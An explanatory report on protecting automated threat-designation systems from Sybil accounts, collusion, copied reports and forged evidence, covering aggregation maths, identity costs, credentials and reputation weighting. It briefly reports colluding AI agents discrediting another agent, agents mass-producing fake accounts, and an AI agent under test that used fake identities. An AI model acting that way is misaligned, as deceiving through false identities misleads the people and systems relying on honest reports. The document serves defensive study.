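# Protecting automated threat designation from fake and coordinated reports

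## How reports become a threat designation

A *threat designation* is an automated system's decision to treat a target as dangerous. The target may be a person, an account, a file, a machine or an organisation, and the designation can lead to action against it. For example, a mail server may refuse its messages, a social network may remove its account, or a hosting company may take its server offline. Many systems reach the decision partly by adding up *reports*, which are claims, with or without evidence, that the target is dangerous. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many reports into one score or decision.

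Pooling reports makes sense because no single observer sees much. One mail server receives a small fraction of what a spammer sends, but a thousand servers together receive a good part of it. However, the system can tell reporters apart only by their *identities* (accounts, keys or credentials), and an identity may not match one person. Someone who controls many identities, or persuades many people to file the same complaint, can make an innocent target look widely accused.

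### What goes in and what comes out

The system often gathers its own material alongside the reports it receives. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security tools that run on large language models, covers several that sort alerts before a deeper investigation starts. One combines three AI agents that verify email, read logs and scan IP addresses, and it reached 93.6% detection accuracy in its developers' test. *Corroboration* is support for a report from evidence that the reporters did not supply and could not control.

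A system may also store data about the reporters. A *reputation* is a score, based on a reporter's past reports, that determines how much their next report counts. Some designs require a *bond*, a deposit that the reporter submits with the report and loses if the system marks the report as false.

AbuseIPDB, a public database where system administrators report IP addresses for abuse such as spam and break-in attempts, uses a simple aggregation rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each address gets a score from 0 to 100. The base value is the natural logarithm of the number of distinct user reports. Older reports count for less, and a few reporter traits, such as being a verified webmaster, add a little weight. The operators call the score very conservative, because other sites may use it to block connections.

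*SocialFilter* (Sirivianos, Yang and Kim, 2009), an older research design, puts far more into the reporter's weight. It proposes a network of mail servers that warn one another about spammers, with each warning stating how confident the reporter is that the sender is a spammer. The receiving server multiplies its trust in the reporter by the reporter's uniqueness, an estimate of how likely it is not to be one of a crowd of fake identities. The product is the reporter's weight, which the server uses to take a weighted average of the confidences. In the paper's example, one reporter has trust 0.4 and uniqueness 0.9, so its weight is 0.36, and it is 50% confident. A second has trust 0.648 and uniqueness 0.8, so its weight is about 0.52, and it is 100% confident. The weighted average is 0.795. In the paper's simulations, a server blocked any sender who scored above 0.5.

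*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) sorts the abuse of hotlines and reporting platforms by victim. *Weaponised* reports harm a private person. The extreme case is swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police confront the target, sometimes fatally. *Poison* reports harm the platform by filling it with plausible falsehoods until its operators can no longer pick out the true reports. The paper's data, 5,164 call logs from a United States hotline for crimes by immigrants, mostly record cruder attacks on the hotline itself, in which callers told stories about UFOs, played music or stayed silent, so they provide little evidence about false accusations against individuals.

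### What independent reports are worth

Probability theory gives a different rule from AbuseIPDB's logarithm and SocialFilter's average. Deriving it shows which assumption an attacker exploits.

Let D stand for "the target is dangerous" and R₁ to Rₙ for the reports received. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, is

P(D | R₁…Rₙ) / P(not D | R₁…Rₙ) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(R₁…Rₙ | D) / P(R₁…Rₙ | not D)]

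The first bracket is the prior odds, before anyone has reported. The second compares how probable this whole set of reports is if the target is dangerous with how probable it is if the target is harmless. For a single report that comparison is its *likelihood ratio*. Reports are *independent* if their errors have no common cause once the truth about the target is fixed. In that case the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities, on the top and on the bottom of the fraction, and the second bracket splits into one factor per report:

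posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 is dangerous, and that each reporter files reports against 20% of the dangerous targets they meet and 1% of the harmless ones. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 20, so each independent report multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 20.

| Reports received | Probability of danger if the reports are independent | Probability of danger if one person filed them all |
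|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.2% or less |
| 3 | 44% | 0.2% or less |
| 4 | 94% | 0.2% or less |

The right-hand column follows from the same theorem. Without independence, the second bracket still splits into factors, but each factor is now conditional on the earlier reports. The second factor, for example, is how much more probable the second report is if the target is dangerous than if it is not, given that the first has already come in. If one person files all the reports and always uses all four accounts, the second, third and fourth reports are certain once he has filed the first, whether or not the target is dangerous. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 1, and the odds stay at 20 to 9,999.

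The figure is an upper bound if liars are at least as likely as honest witnesses to use extra accounts, which seems a safe assumption. If an adversary would accuse the target whether or not it was dangerous, his four reports carry no information and leave the probability at the prior, 0.01%. The *effective number of reports* is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the dependent ones received. It is at most one in either case.

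Among a million targets, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The reporter with four accounts accuses 20 of the dangerous targets and 9,999 of the harmless ones. An aggregation rule that assumes the four reports are independent gives each of these 10,019 targets a 94% probability of being dangerous, but only 20 of them are. If the reports really were independent, all four would accuse a given harmless target about once in a hundred million cases.

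Silence is also evidence. In the example, each observer who could have reported but did not contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, and ten such observers would lower the four-report figure from 94% to about 66%. A system that records only accusations cannot account for observers who watched the target and saw nothing amiss, which biases it towards designation.

The two real designs reduce the effect of this arithmetic but don't eliminate it. Under AbuseIPDB's logarithm, going from 10 reporters to 20 adds no more to the base value than going from one to two, so each extra account adds less, whether it is fake or real. AbuseIPDB says the formula stops any single reporter from overpowering the score, but it can do that only if each reporter has just one account. SocialFilter uses a weighted average, so the number of reports doesn't in itself raise the score. If only one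 reporter has filed, however, the weight cancels out of the fraction, and a report made with full confidence scores 1.0 however little the receiving server trusts its source, provided that trust is above zero. The simulation behind the SocialFilter paper's headline result of no false positives assumed that nobody files false reports. In a separate test with colluding spammers, Sirivianos and colleagues found the false-positive rate "very limited", because the spammers' reports soon conflicted with those of honest servers, which then stopped trusting them.

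### The Sybil attack and Douceur's lemmas

In a *Sybil attack*, one party presents many identities to gain more influence than one party should have. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a system can prevent this without an authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party. He considered peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data for one another and keep copies in several places for safety, but the copies give no protection if all those places are the same machine.

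His model deliberately favors the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works, so no one can steal another's identity. Some parties are honest and present one identity each. The others may do anything their resources allow. A newcomer can prove that it is distinct only by performing a task that one party could not perform twice over. Four lemmas show that these assumptions give the defenders little help.

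An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest party the system wants to admit can present ρ identities, because he can pass any test ρ times if that party can pass it once. Douceur described tests that limit him to about that number. The system can require an answer within a short interval, require each identity to store a large block of unique data, or set a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but one step to check. Each test creates an *identity cost*, which is the money, time, effort or exposure needed to obtain one identity that may report.

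The second lemma is that one attacker can obtain as many identities as he likes unless the system tests them all at the same moment. Otherwise he can pass the test once, free his computer, and pass it again under another name. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the system can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and expel any identity that fails. But such a test ties up most of every honest participant's disk for as long as it runs.

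Suppose instead that the system admits any new identity that q accepted identities vouch for. By the third lemma, a group of attackers can then create unlimited identities if it has at least q members, or if its pooled resources match those of q minimally equipped parties plus one more for each attacker. If q is five, two attackers with the combined resources of seven such parties are enough. They gain five identities by passing tests, and those five can then vouch for any number of invented ones.

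According to the fourth lemma, if the honest parties do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can visit them in batches, using a different name for each batch and collecting q vouchers each time. With 100 honest parties and q set to ten, he gets ten accepted identities. A system that could survive 30% of its identities being hostile can then survive only 3% of its participants being hostile.

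Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions hold: all parties have nearly identical resources, all parties test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of hostile or faulty parties in the whole system. He considered none of these conditions realistic at large scale. A certification company can serve as the authority, but a network that identifies each machine by its IP address also relies on one, the body that allocates addresses, whether or not the network's designers realized it. Douceur warned that a change in how addresses are allocated could remove this protection without anyone noticing.

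The result comes from peer-to-peer networks, but most systems that make threat designations have a central operator. The lemmas therefore leave room for a defense, but the operator has to act as the authority or rely on an outside one. An operator who accepts any working email address is relying on email providers, which don't guarantee one address per person. A *personhood credential*, which shows that its holder is one real person without revealing which one, would be a closer fit. The lemmas don't address whether any authority can fill this role cheaply, or without exposing reporters who have reason to hide their identities.

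### Four sources of false consensus

A Sybil attack is only one way a harmless target can accumulate many matching reports. The four ways below produce similar input for an aggregation rule but need different remedies.

One party may hold many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than 1.5 million agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, reports that security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 humans. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, but a rule that counted each agent as a separate witness would count some people dozens of times.

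Real people may also agree to file the same false report under their own identities, which is *collusion*. BusinessWorld reported that the organisers of E47, a Vietnamese group Facebook removed in 2021, mobilised members to report posts they disliked. Later that year the company removed a separate Vietnamese network that had filed hundreds or thousands of false complaints against individual critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* described the network's accounts as mainly authentic and duplicate ones (Gleicher, 2021). The network combined collusion with duplicate accounts, so deleting every duplicate would not have stopped the authentic accounts from reporting.

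An address can be wrongly designated a threat even when every reporter is honest, because reporters may copy one another. For example, an administrator may see that an address already has a bad score, block it, and then report it, so one mistake can look like several confirmations. AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* forbids reports based on the site's own score, calling them "circular logic", though the site probably cannot always detect them.

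The last source is fabricated evidence shown to many honest reporters. Tor, a network of volunteer relays that hides who is visiting which website, was attacked this way in October 2024. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's forum, describes how an attacker sent connection requests across the internet with the relays' addresses forged as the sender. Automated monitors on the receiving machines mistook the requests for hostile scans and sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies, some of which cut the relays off. The post refers to a few relays, while Gustavo Gus of the Tor Project put the number of nodes at 50 to 150 in OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election*. The complaints came from separate organisations with real logs, but they were all wrong because the traffic was forged. AbuseIPDB tries to prevent this by accepting a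 report of an ordinary connection only if the two machines completed their opening handshake, which requires the sender to receive a reply. An attacker who forges the sender's address normally never receives that reply.

A Sybil defence here means any measure that limits how many identities one party can present. It addresses the first source and also limits the second, because conspirators can then present no more identities than they have members. But even if the system in the worked example guaranteed one identity per person, four friends who agree on a lie would still produce a score of 94%. So would one mistaken witness and three people who repeat his account, or four honest monitors that logged the same forged traffic.

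### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies have looked at a protective AI that adds up and acts on accusations manufactured by an adversary. Most of what researchers know about the defences comes from malware detection, content moderation, blocklists, hotlines, courts and economic theory. The probability rule applies unchanged across fields, but measured rates do not carry over. For example, how often Facebook users lie in their complaints is a poor guide to how often companies' security agents will lie in theirs.

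The closest work on AI agents addresses the problem only indirectly. *GroupGuard* (2026) models colluding agents in a group discussion, including an attack in which they repeatedly cast doubt on one agent, whether or not it is right. The victim loses standing in the discussion, but no system designates it as a threat. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a live registry where AI agents build up public ratings under the ERC-8004 standard. It finds that, among rated agents in its main category of working agents that offer services, 81% had received feedback that the study flags as Sybil. The fake feedback there is praise, and nobody has shown that Sybil accounts would make false accusations as readily. Reid and colleagues judge that no reputation system now in use among AI agents meets the requirement of resisting Sybil attacks.

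Planted evidence gets even less attention. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) presents SHIELD, an intrusion detector that uses a language model to read a company's logs and describe the attack it finds. Its threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs. The study does test an intruder who injects log entries, but the intruder's aim is to escape detection, not to get an innocent machine flagged as malicious.

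## Making each reporting identity cost something

An operator who cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person can still make accounts expensive. If each one costs enough, an attacker who needs several may decide that the false accusation isn't worth the money. But honest witnesses usually have to pay the same price.

### How high the price would have to be

Suppose k reports trigger a designation and each identity costs c. A Sybil attack then costs k × c, and an attacker who values the designation at V gives up only if

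c > V / k

An attacker who values the result at $10,000 and needs four identities is deterred only if each one costs more than $2,500. If he expects to succeed only half the time, the threshold falls to $1,250. An honest reporter pays the same price, so she will report only if it is worth at least that much to her. Few witnesses would pay $2,500, because most of the benefit of a true report goes to other people.

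The operator can raise the threshold k instead. With a threshold of 100 reports, each identity needs to cost only a little over $100, and with a threshold of 10,000, only a little over $1. But a dangerous target must then draw that many honest reports. If 20% of the people who meet a dangerous target report it, as in the earlier example, it takes on average 20 observers to produce four reports and 500 to produce 100. Even a threshold of four is reached only about 59% of the time with 20 observers. A target that harms a few people at a time would never reach 100.

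Together, the honest witnesses also pay k × c, the same as the attacker. A price therefore favours true reports only when honest people already have the identity for another reason. Most people already have one phone number, for example, while the attacker has to get three more. The operator needs a check that makes the first identity almost free and each additional one expensive.

The formula also overstates the attacker's cost if he can reuse his identities. Four accounts at $10 each, used against 100 targets, cost him 40 cents per target. The operator can close accounts that file false reports, but only after learning that the reports were false.

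### Computational puzzles

In a computational puzzle of the kind Douceur described, the reporter's computer searches for a number that meets some condition, and the operator's server checks the answer. The operator doesn't learn who the reporter is, which suits a witness who must stay anonymous. But computing time is cheap to rent, and criminals who control other people's infected machines get it for free. If a machine like the reporter's rents for five cents an hour, a puzzle that costs an attacker $2,500 would keep the reporter's computer busy for 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years.

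The price per identity may also fall over a long campaign. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about open networks with no authority to admit members, defines C(s,T) as the least an attacker must spend to hold the influence of s participants for T periods. It argues that C(s,T) grows more slowly than s × T if the resource behind that influence can be split up, moved between identities and reused in the next period, and gives the same total influence however the attacker divides it. Computing power and capital have all four properties. This generalizes Douceur's point that one computer can pass the same test under many names.

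Maleki and colleagues conclude that the cost can keep pace with s × T only if each participant has a separate channel whose output nobody can transfer or save for later. Requiring people to be present at a set time comes close to this. The Idena network asks all its participants to solve picture puzzles during the same two-minute window, which makes it hard for one person to pass twice. The method works only while AI systems can't solve the puzzles, and it requires an honest witness to show up at the set time.

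### Phone numbers

A phone check shows only that the person registering can read a text message sent to a certain number. The platform sends a code and relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one customer can get. Trend Micro, a security company, describes services that sell only the code. The seller receives the text message and passes the code to the attacker, who needs neither a phone nor control of the number.

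The sellers run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The first two columns below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and cover the year to July 2025. The other two are calculated from them.

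| Code bought | Average price | Cost of four | Identities needed for the attack to cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $0.40 | 100,000 |
| All platforms, United States | $0.26 | $1.04 | about 38,500 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $4.08 | about 9,800 |
| All platforms, Japan | $4.93 | $19.72 | about 2,000 |

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* puts the typical price of a code at around 50 cents, so four would cost $2. But some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large seller and over 90% of the time with codes from another. If the sellers charge for failures, a 26-cent code works out at about $1.24 per working account from the first and less than 29 cents from the second. Much of the gap comes from the type of number. Many platforms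 recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account also rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, which the researchers attributed to extra demand. A 15% rise would add only about 60 cents to the $4.08 price of four WhatsApp codes. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram, where a buyer can register an account in one country and use it in another.

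Regulation can raise prices too. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and its telecoms regulator, Ofcom, planned new rules for phone companies to take effect alongside the ban. But sellers can switch countries. After Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers stopped offering Russian codes, but those based in Russia went on selling codes for other countries. An operator who accepts numbers from anywhere is protected only by the price in the cheapest country. An operator who accepts only Japanese numbers raises the price, but shuts out foreign witnesses and relies on a rule under which the phone company learns who each witness is.

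### Account age, payment and identity documents

A platform can require reporters' accounts to be at least a year old, which it can check in its own records without burdening established users. But attackers can open accounts early and wait. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store as "pre-aged inventory". Meta discusses them under fraud, so the owners may never have meant to file false reports, but old accounts would work equally well for that. Waiting is expensive mainly because the platform deletes some of the accounts in the meantime. If it deletes nine in ten, each surviving 10-cent account effectively costs $1.

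An impatient attacker can buy an account that already has a history. *SecuritySnack*, a report on online account shops by the security company DomainTools, found TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers, Amazon cloud accounts at $30 to $70, and Google advertising accounts at £5 to €300, which the seller promoted as having "high trust". Even the most expensive costs far less than $2,500. But a witness who opens a new account to stay anonymous fails the age test, because her account looks just like a new fake one.

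Charging a fee lets the operator set c directly. The payment company checks that the money arrives, but an attacker can pay with his own money or a stolen card. Unlike with a bond, the reporter doesn't get the fee back when her report proves true. If she pays by card, she also leaves a record of her name.

Government identity checks are much harder to pass many times. The state or a private verification company examines a passport or identity card and often compares it with the holder's face. Few people have more than one or two such documents, so an attacker has to steal other people's, pay to borrow them, or buy accounts that are already verified. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop advertising TikTok accounts as real-name verified, though the advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work. These checks are also the riskiest for a frightened witness. The verifier learns her name,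 which could reach the person she accused through a court order, a data leak or a bribed employee.

### How many fake accounts platforms remove

Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Recent quarterly totals ranged from 687 million, in the second quarter of 2025, to 1.4 billion, in the last quarter of 2024. Meta's systems found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion before any user reported them, but that percentage doesn't count the fake accounts Meta missed. Meta's estimate of the share of fake accounts on Facebook, published under the EU's disinformation code, is a better guide. It estimated that they made up about 5% of daily active people in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4% in the previous quarter.

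TikTok's counts are also large. It prevented the creation of more than 352 million fake accounts worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, and removed 86.3 million in the first quarter, according to Identity Magazine's *TikTok Strengthens Platform Safety Across MENA* (2026). In the United States alone, it removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter and blocked 64.8 million spam accounts at creation. These American figures were well above earlier ones, which Hutchinson (2026) noted in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* could mean either more spammers or better detection. The companies count these accounts themselves, and *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* argues that independent auditors should check the counts.

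Mass removal has not made fake accounts expensive. In the Cambridge price data, a code for a Meta account averaged eight cents, and the data overlap with a period when Meta removed between 687 million and 1.4 billion fake Facebook accounts a quarter.

### AI agents and the supply of identities

An AI agent has no body, passport or phone contract, so anyone who can run one copy can run thousands. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents and assumes that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost. The paper does not measure that cost, but Moltbook shows that it can be very low.

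In January 2026 the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports an average of 88 agents per human owner. Within days the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, according to Fortune (2026). Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a simple loop could have created millions of agents, and it could not tell an AI agent from a person running a script. If four reports from Moltbook agents were enough for a threat designation, an owner with 88 agents could get 22 targets designated without using any agent twice.

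A system could count owners instead of agents, which would reduce 1.5 million possible reporters to 17,000. Even that may overstate the number of people, because the owner records held email addresses and X handles, and one person can have several of each. Identities were also easy to steal because the database contained every agent's login keys. An outsider could have posted as a well-known, highly rated agent without first building a reputation.

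Agents can also do the work of running fake accounts, such as wording each complaint differently and keeping an old account looking active. According to the University of Cambridge, a network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that an AI agent it was testing had used fake identities.

Ramil and colleagues would tie each agent cryptographically to a person responsible for what it does. An operator could then count the people behind the agents, provided one person can't pass as several.

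### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, proposed a credential meant to guarantee this without revealing who the person is. It has two requirements. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder can use it without anyone being able to trace her across services, even if the services and the issuer compare notes. The issuer first checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by meeting her or examining a document. When she joins a service, her credential produces a pseudonym for that service alone. If she tries to open a second account there, the service sees the same pseudonym again. (The cryptography comes in a later section.)

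The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. It also comes close to distributing the burden as the arithmetic requires. An honest person enrols once and can use the credential everywhere, while an attacker who wants a second identity has to obtain another person's credential.

World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, is a working attempt to limit each person to one credential. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and converts the image into a code, which the system compares with the codes already registered. If there is no match, the person receives a credential and can later prove that she holds one without revealing which. Tools for Humanity was still expanding the scheme in 2026, although Spain's data protection authority had ordered it to stop collecting data in Spain in 2024 and Kenya's High Court had ordered it to delete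 biometric data in 2025.

The European Union is approaching the problem through government identity. Under a 2024 regulation, each member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds officially certified facts about its owner and can disclose one of them, such as being over 18, without the rest. It is voluntary and free for individuals. Users can also create pseudonyms, but the regulation does not limit each person to one per service, so the wallet alone doesn't stop someone from reporting twice under different pseudonyms.

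### Exclusion, issuer power and resale

Some people go without a credential because they have no documents, live far from an enrolment centre, or distrust whoever runs it. Biometric systems also reject some people by mistake, and do so more often as enrolment grows. If two different people's scans match once in a billion comparisons and 10 million people have enrolled, about 1% of honest newcomers will seem to have registered already. The usual response is to offer several ways to enrol and to keep accepting reports from people without a credential, but give those reports less weight. This helps, but undocumented migrants and dissidents are among those most likely to lack a credential, and they often have the strongest reasons to report anonymously. A later section covers how many honest complaints such filters lose.

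An issuer can also silence people by refusing or withdrawing their credentials, and it can create credentials for people who don't exist. A government that issues credentials could easily invent any number of accusers to have a critic designated as a threat. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls access. But if the operator accepts four issuers and can't compare their lists, one person may hold four credentials and reach a threshold of four alone. To be sure that at least four people are behind the reports, the operator would have to require 13 reports, because three people could supply 12. If honest witnesses held only one credential each, 13 of them would then have to report. Adding issuers also makes it more likely that one is corrupt. The operator can cap how many reports from any one issuer count towards a designation, but this also discards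 true reports when most of the witnesses live in the same country.

Resale is the hardest objection to answer. An attacker with a credential of his own needs three more to reach four reports. If the designation is worth $10,000 to him, he can pay up to about $3,333 for the use of each. Many people would probably accept far less to file one false complaint under a pseudonym. An issuer can make credentials expire, so a stolen one soon stops working, or require a face scan at each use. Neither measure stops a willing seller, who can scan her own face and send whatever report the attacker has written. The operator can permanently ban her pseudonym if it discovers the lie, but the ban applies only to that service, because the protection that keeps witnesses safe also prevents anyone from tracing her across services.

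Credentials work better against large numbers of fake reporters than against small groups. An attacker who could once register 10,000 agents in an afternoon would have to recruit 10,000 people, any of whom might expose him. Recruiting three people is much easier, and the attack then becomes collusion among real people.

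## Weighting reporters by their track record

An attacker who recruits three people with genuine credentials passes every check in the previous section. The operator can still weight each report by how often the reporter has been right before, so that a stranger's accusation counts for less than one from someone with a long and accurate history.

### From a record to a weight

Suppose the operator has checked 20 of a reporter's past judgements and found 18 right and 2 wrong. Her accuracy, p, is the probability that she judges a target correctly. If the operator starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the estimate

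(right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 0.86

The added counts prevent a short record from producing an extreme estimate. One correct judgement gives 2/3, for example, and not 100%.

Suppose she calls a dangerous target dangerous with probability p and a harmless one dangerous with probability 1 − p. Her accusation then has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), here 19/3 or about 6.3. Independent reports multiply the odds, so their logarithms add up, and the natural weight for each reporter is

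w = log(p / (1 − p))

which is about 1.85 for her. The system starts from the logarithm of the prior odds, adds the weights of those who call the target dangerous and subtracts the weights of those who call it harmless. If 1 target in 10,000 is dangerous, the starting value is −9.21. Five reporters like her add 9.23, which takes the probability of danger to just over 50%.

This rule relies on the reports being independent and on the operator knowing which past judgements were right. Each reporter must also be equally accurate on dangerous and harmless targets, on easy and hard cases, and in the future as in the past. The reporters in the first section accused 20% of dangerous targets and 1% of harmless ones, so they were not equally accurate on both. An accusation from one of them should get a weight of log 20, or 3.0, but silence should get only −0.21.

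The meaning of 19/22 also depends on what the operator counts. If the record covers only accusations, 19/22 estimates the share of her accusations that are true, which depends on how common danger was among the targets she saw. If one in ten of those targets was dangerous, the likelihood ratio of her accusation is 57, nine times the figure above.

A newcomer has no record, so the estimate is 1/2 and the weight is log 1, or zero. A thousand new accounts therefore add nothing to the score, which is the main attraction of the method. But the method also gives no weight to a whistleblower who reports the only crime she ever sees, or to a witness who opens a new account for every report to stay anonymous.

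If the operator started newcomers higher, at 0.6, each would have a weight of 0.41, and 23 new accounts would be enough to take the same target past 50%. At 26 cents per American phone code, those accounts would cost $5.98.

A reporter who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so her accusation counts as evidence of innocence. An attacker could exploit this by having accounts with negative weights accuse a dangerous target he wants to protect. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this.

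### Estimating accuracy when the truth is unknown

Sometimes the operator can check. In the mail-server network that Sirivianos and colleagues designed, a server compares another server's reports with its own experience of the same senders. It may also watch a sender purely to test the reporter. Each comparison gives a similarity v between 0 and 1, and the server updates its trust in the reporter to

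new trust = α × old trust + (1 − α) × v

where α sets how slowly old evidence fades. With α at 0.9, one completely false report lowers a fully trusted server from 1.0 to 0.9. (Servers also pass trust along to one another, which the next section covers.)

Many accusations never get a definite answer. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for such cases, developed for doctors who assess the same patients and disagree. It estimates the truth and the reporters' accuracy together:

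1. Guess the truth about each target, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each reporter's error rates by comparing her reports with the guesses.
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to reporters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for dangerous and harmless targets, so it doesn't need the symmetry assumption. It still assumes independence and relies on most of the reporting being honest.

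Suppose four honest reporters and five Sybil accounts each judge 100 targets. The honest reporters are always right. The Sybils are right about 90 targets but call the other ten, all harmless, dangerous. They win the majority vote on those ten by five to four. Measured against the majority, each Sybil account therefore scores 100 out of 100, and each honest reporter scores 90. The formulas above then give each Sybil account a weight of 4.62 and each honest reporter a weight of 2.11. On the ten contested targets, the Sybils' lead grows from 5–4 to 23.1–8.5. The repetition has made the false answer look more certain and the honest reporters look less accurate than the Sybils.

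With six honest reporters, the same calculation would have favored them just as strongly. With five on each side, the reports would look the same if the two groups swapped roles, so the reports alone could not show which group was lying. To tell which reporters are honest, the operator needs some verified information from outside the reports.

One source is the operator's own investigations. If the operator investigates 20 of the 100 targets at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten contested ones. Another source is reports from people the operator chooses itself. Jay Baxter, who works on Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, has described comparing random samples of raters with those who choose to rate a post. A large difference suggests that the volunteers may be malicious. He said Community Notes also uses a "rater reputation" to deal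 with low-quality raters.

### Building a record on easy cases

Random checks work less well against an attacker who rarely lies. If the Sybils had lied about only one target, 20 random investigations would have had a 20% chance of finding it. The rest of the time, the attacker can build a track record on cases that anyone could judge, such as files that every virus scanner already flags.

An account with 20 correct reports out of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 21/22 and a weight of 3.04. Four such accounts can raise the estimated probability that an innocent target is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. To build those records, an attacker needs only 80 easy reports, which a script can file. If the operator later discovers the lie, each account's weight falls only to 2.35, and the four accounts could still raise the probability for a second innocent target to 55%.

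In *IPEK*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026) proposes penalizing lies about serious matters more heavily. The simulated network has 150 vehicles that warn one another about road hazards. Other witnesses compare each report with what they saw and rate the vehicle that sent it. A central authority combines the ratings and revokes the access of vehicles with low trust. The main attacker reports potholes correctly and then conceals an accident.

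In IPEK, a correct report raises a vehicle's trust by a fraction of its distance from 1, and a false report lowers it by a fraction of its current value. Both effects grow with the severity of the event and the sensitivity of the location, but the penalty grows faster. If a vehicle with trust 0.8 sends one false report about the most serious kind of event, its trust falls to 0.265. It then needs 43 correct reports on trivial events to recover, or nine on serious ones. Under the simple count, an account with 18 correct reports and 2 false ones needs only seven more correct reports to recover from another false one, even if all seven are about trivial events.

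In the simulations, the severity scaling helped when the attackers behaved as expected. With a quarter of the vehicles hostile, removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.845 to 0.745. This score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of revoked vehicles that were attackers. But the scaling did slight harm against attackers who ignored severity and alternated between honesty and lying. The chance that a random attacker ranked below a random honest vehicle was 0.876 with the scaling and 0.913 without it.

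The larger penalty also lowers the trust of honest reporters. Abasıkeleş-Turgut calculates that if other witnesses judge a vehicle wrong 5% of the time, its trust drifts towards 0.91 if it reports trivial events and 0.79 if it reports grave ones. A system that applied the same rule to accusations would be hardest on people who report serious wrongdoing and occasionally make a mistake.

### Why newcomers start with little trust

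A dishonest reporter with a bad record can also open a new account. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this the whitewashing attack. It limits the effect of any penalty, because a reporter will abandon an account that carries less weight than a new one.

Let V₁ be the value of an established identity to its holder, V₀ the value of a new one, F the cost of obtaining a new one, and g the gain from one false report. Even if the system catches every lie, lying is unprofitable only if

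V₁ − V₀ + F > g

If new identities are free, F is zero, and only the gap in value between an established identity and a new one deters lying. The operator can make an established identity only so valuable. Beyond that point, it can widen the gap only by treating newcomers worse, including honest ones, because it cannot tell them from returning liars.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a game in which players meet at random, again and again, and decide each time whether to cooperate. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a record. One might hope for a convention that treats newcomers well and still discourages cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than the dues-paying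 one under these conditions:

- there are many players, matched at random in repeated rounds;
- players have finite lives and can change their identities;
- players make mistakes with a small probability that does not vanish.

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. Finite lives matter because honest newcomers keep arriving, so some honest players are always being treated worse until they build a reputation. Mistakes matter because they rule out the threat that everyone will stop cooperating after a single betrayal, since somebody would eventually trigger it by accident.

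The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reporting system, which is a different game, but the inequality does. A reporter's dues are the early reports that the system ignores, so if someone only ever files one report, the system ignores it.

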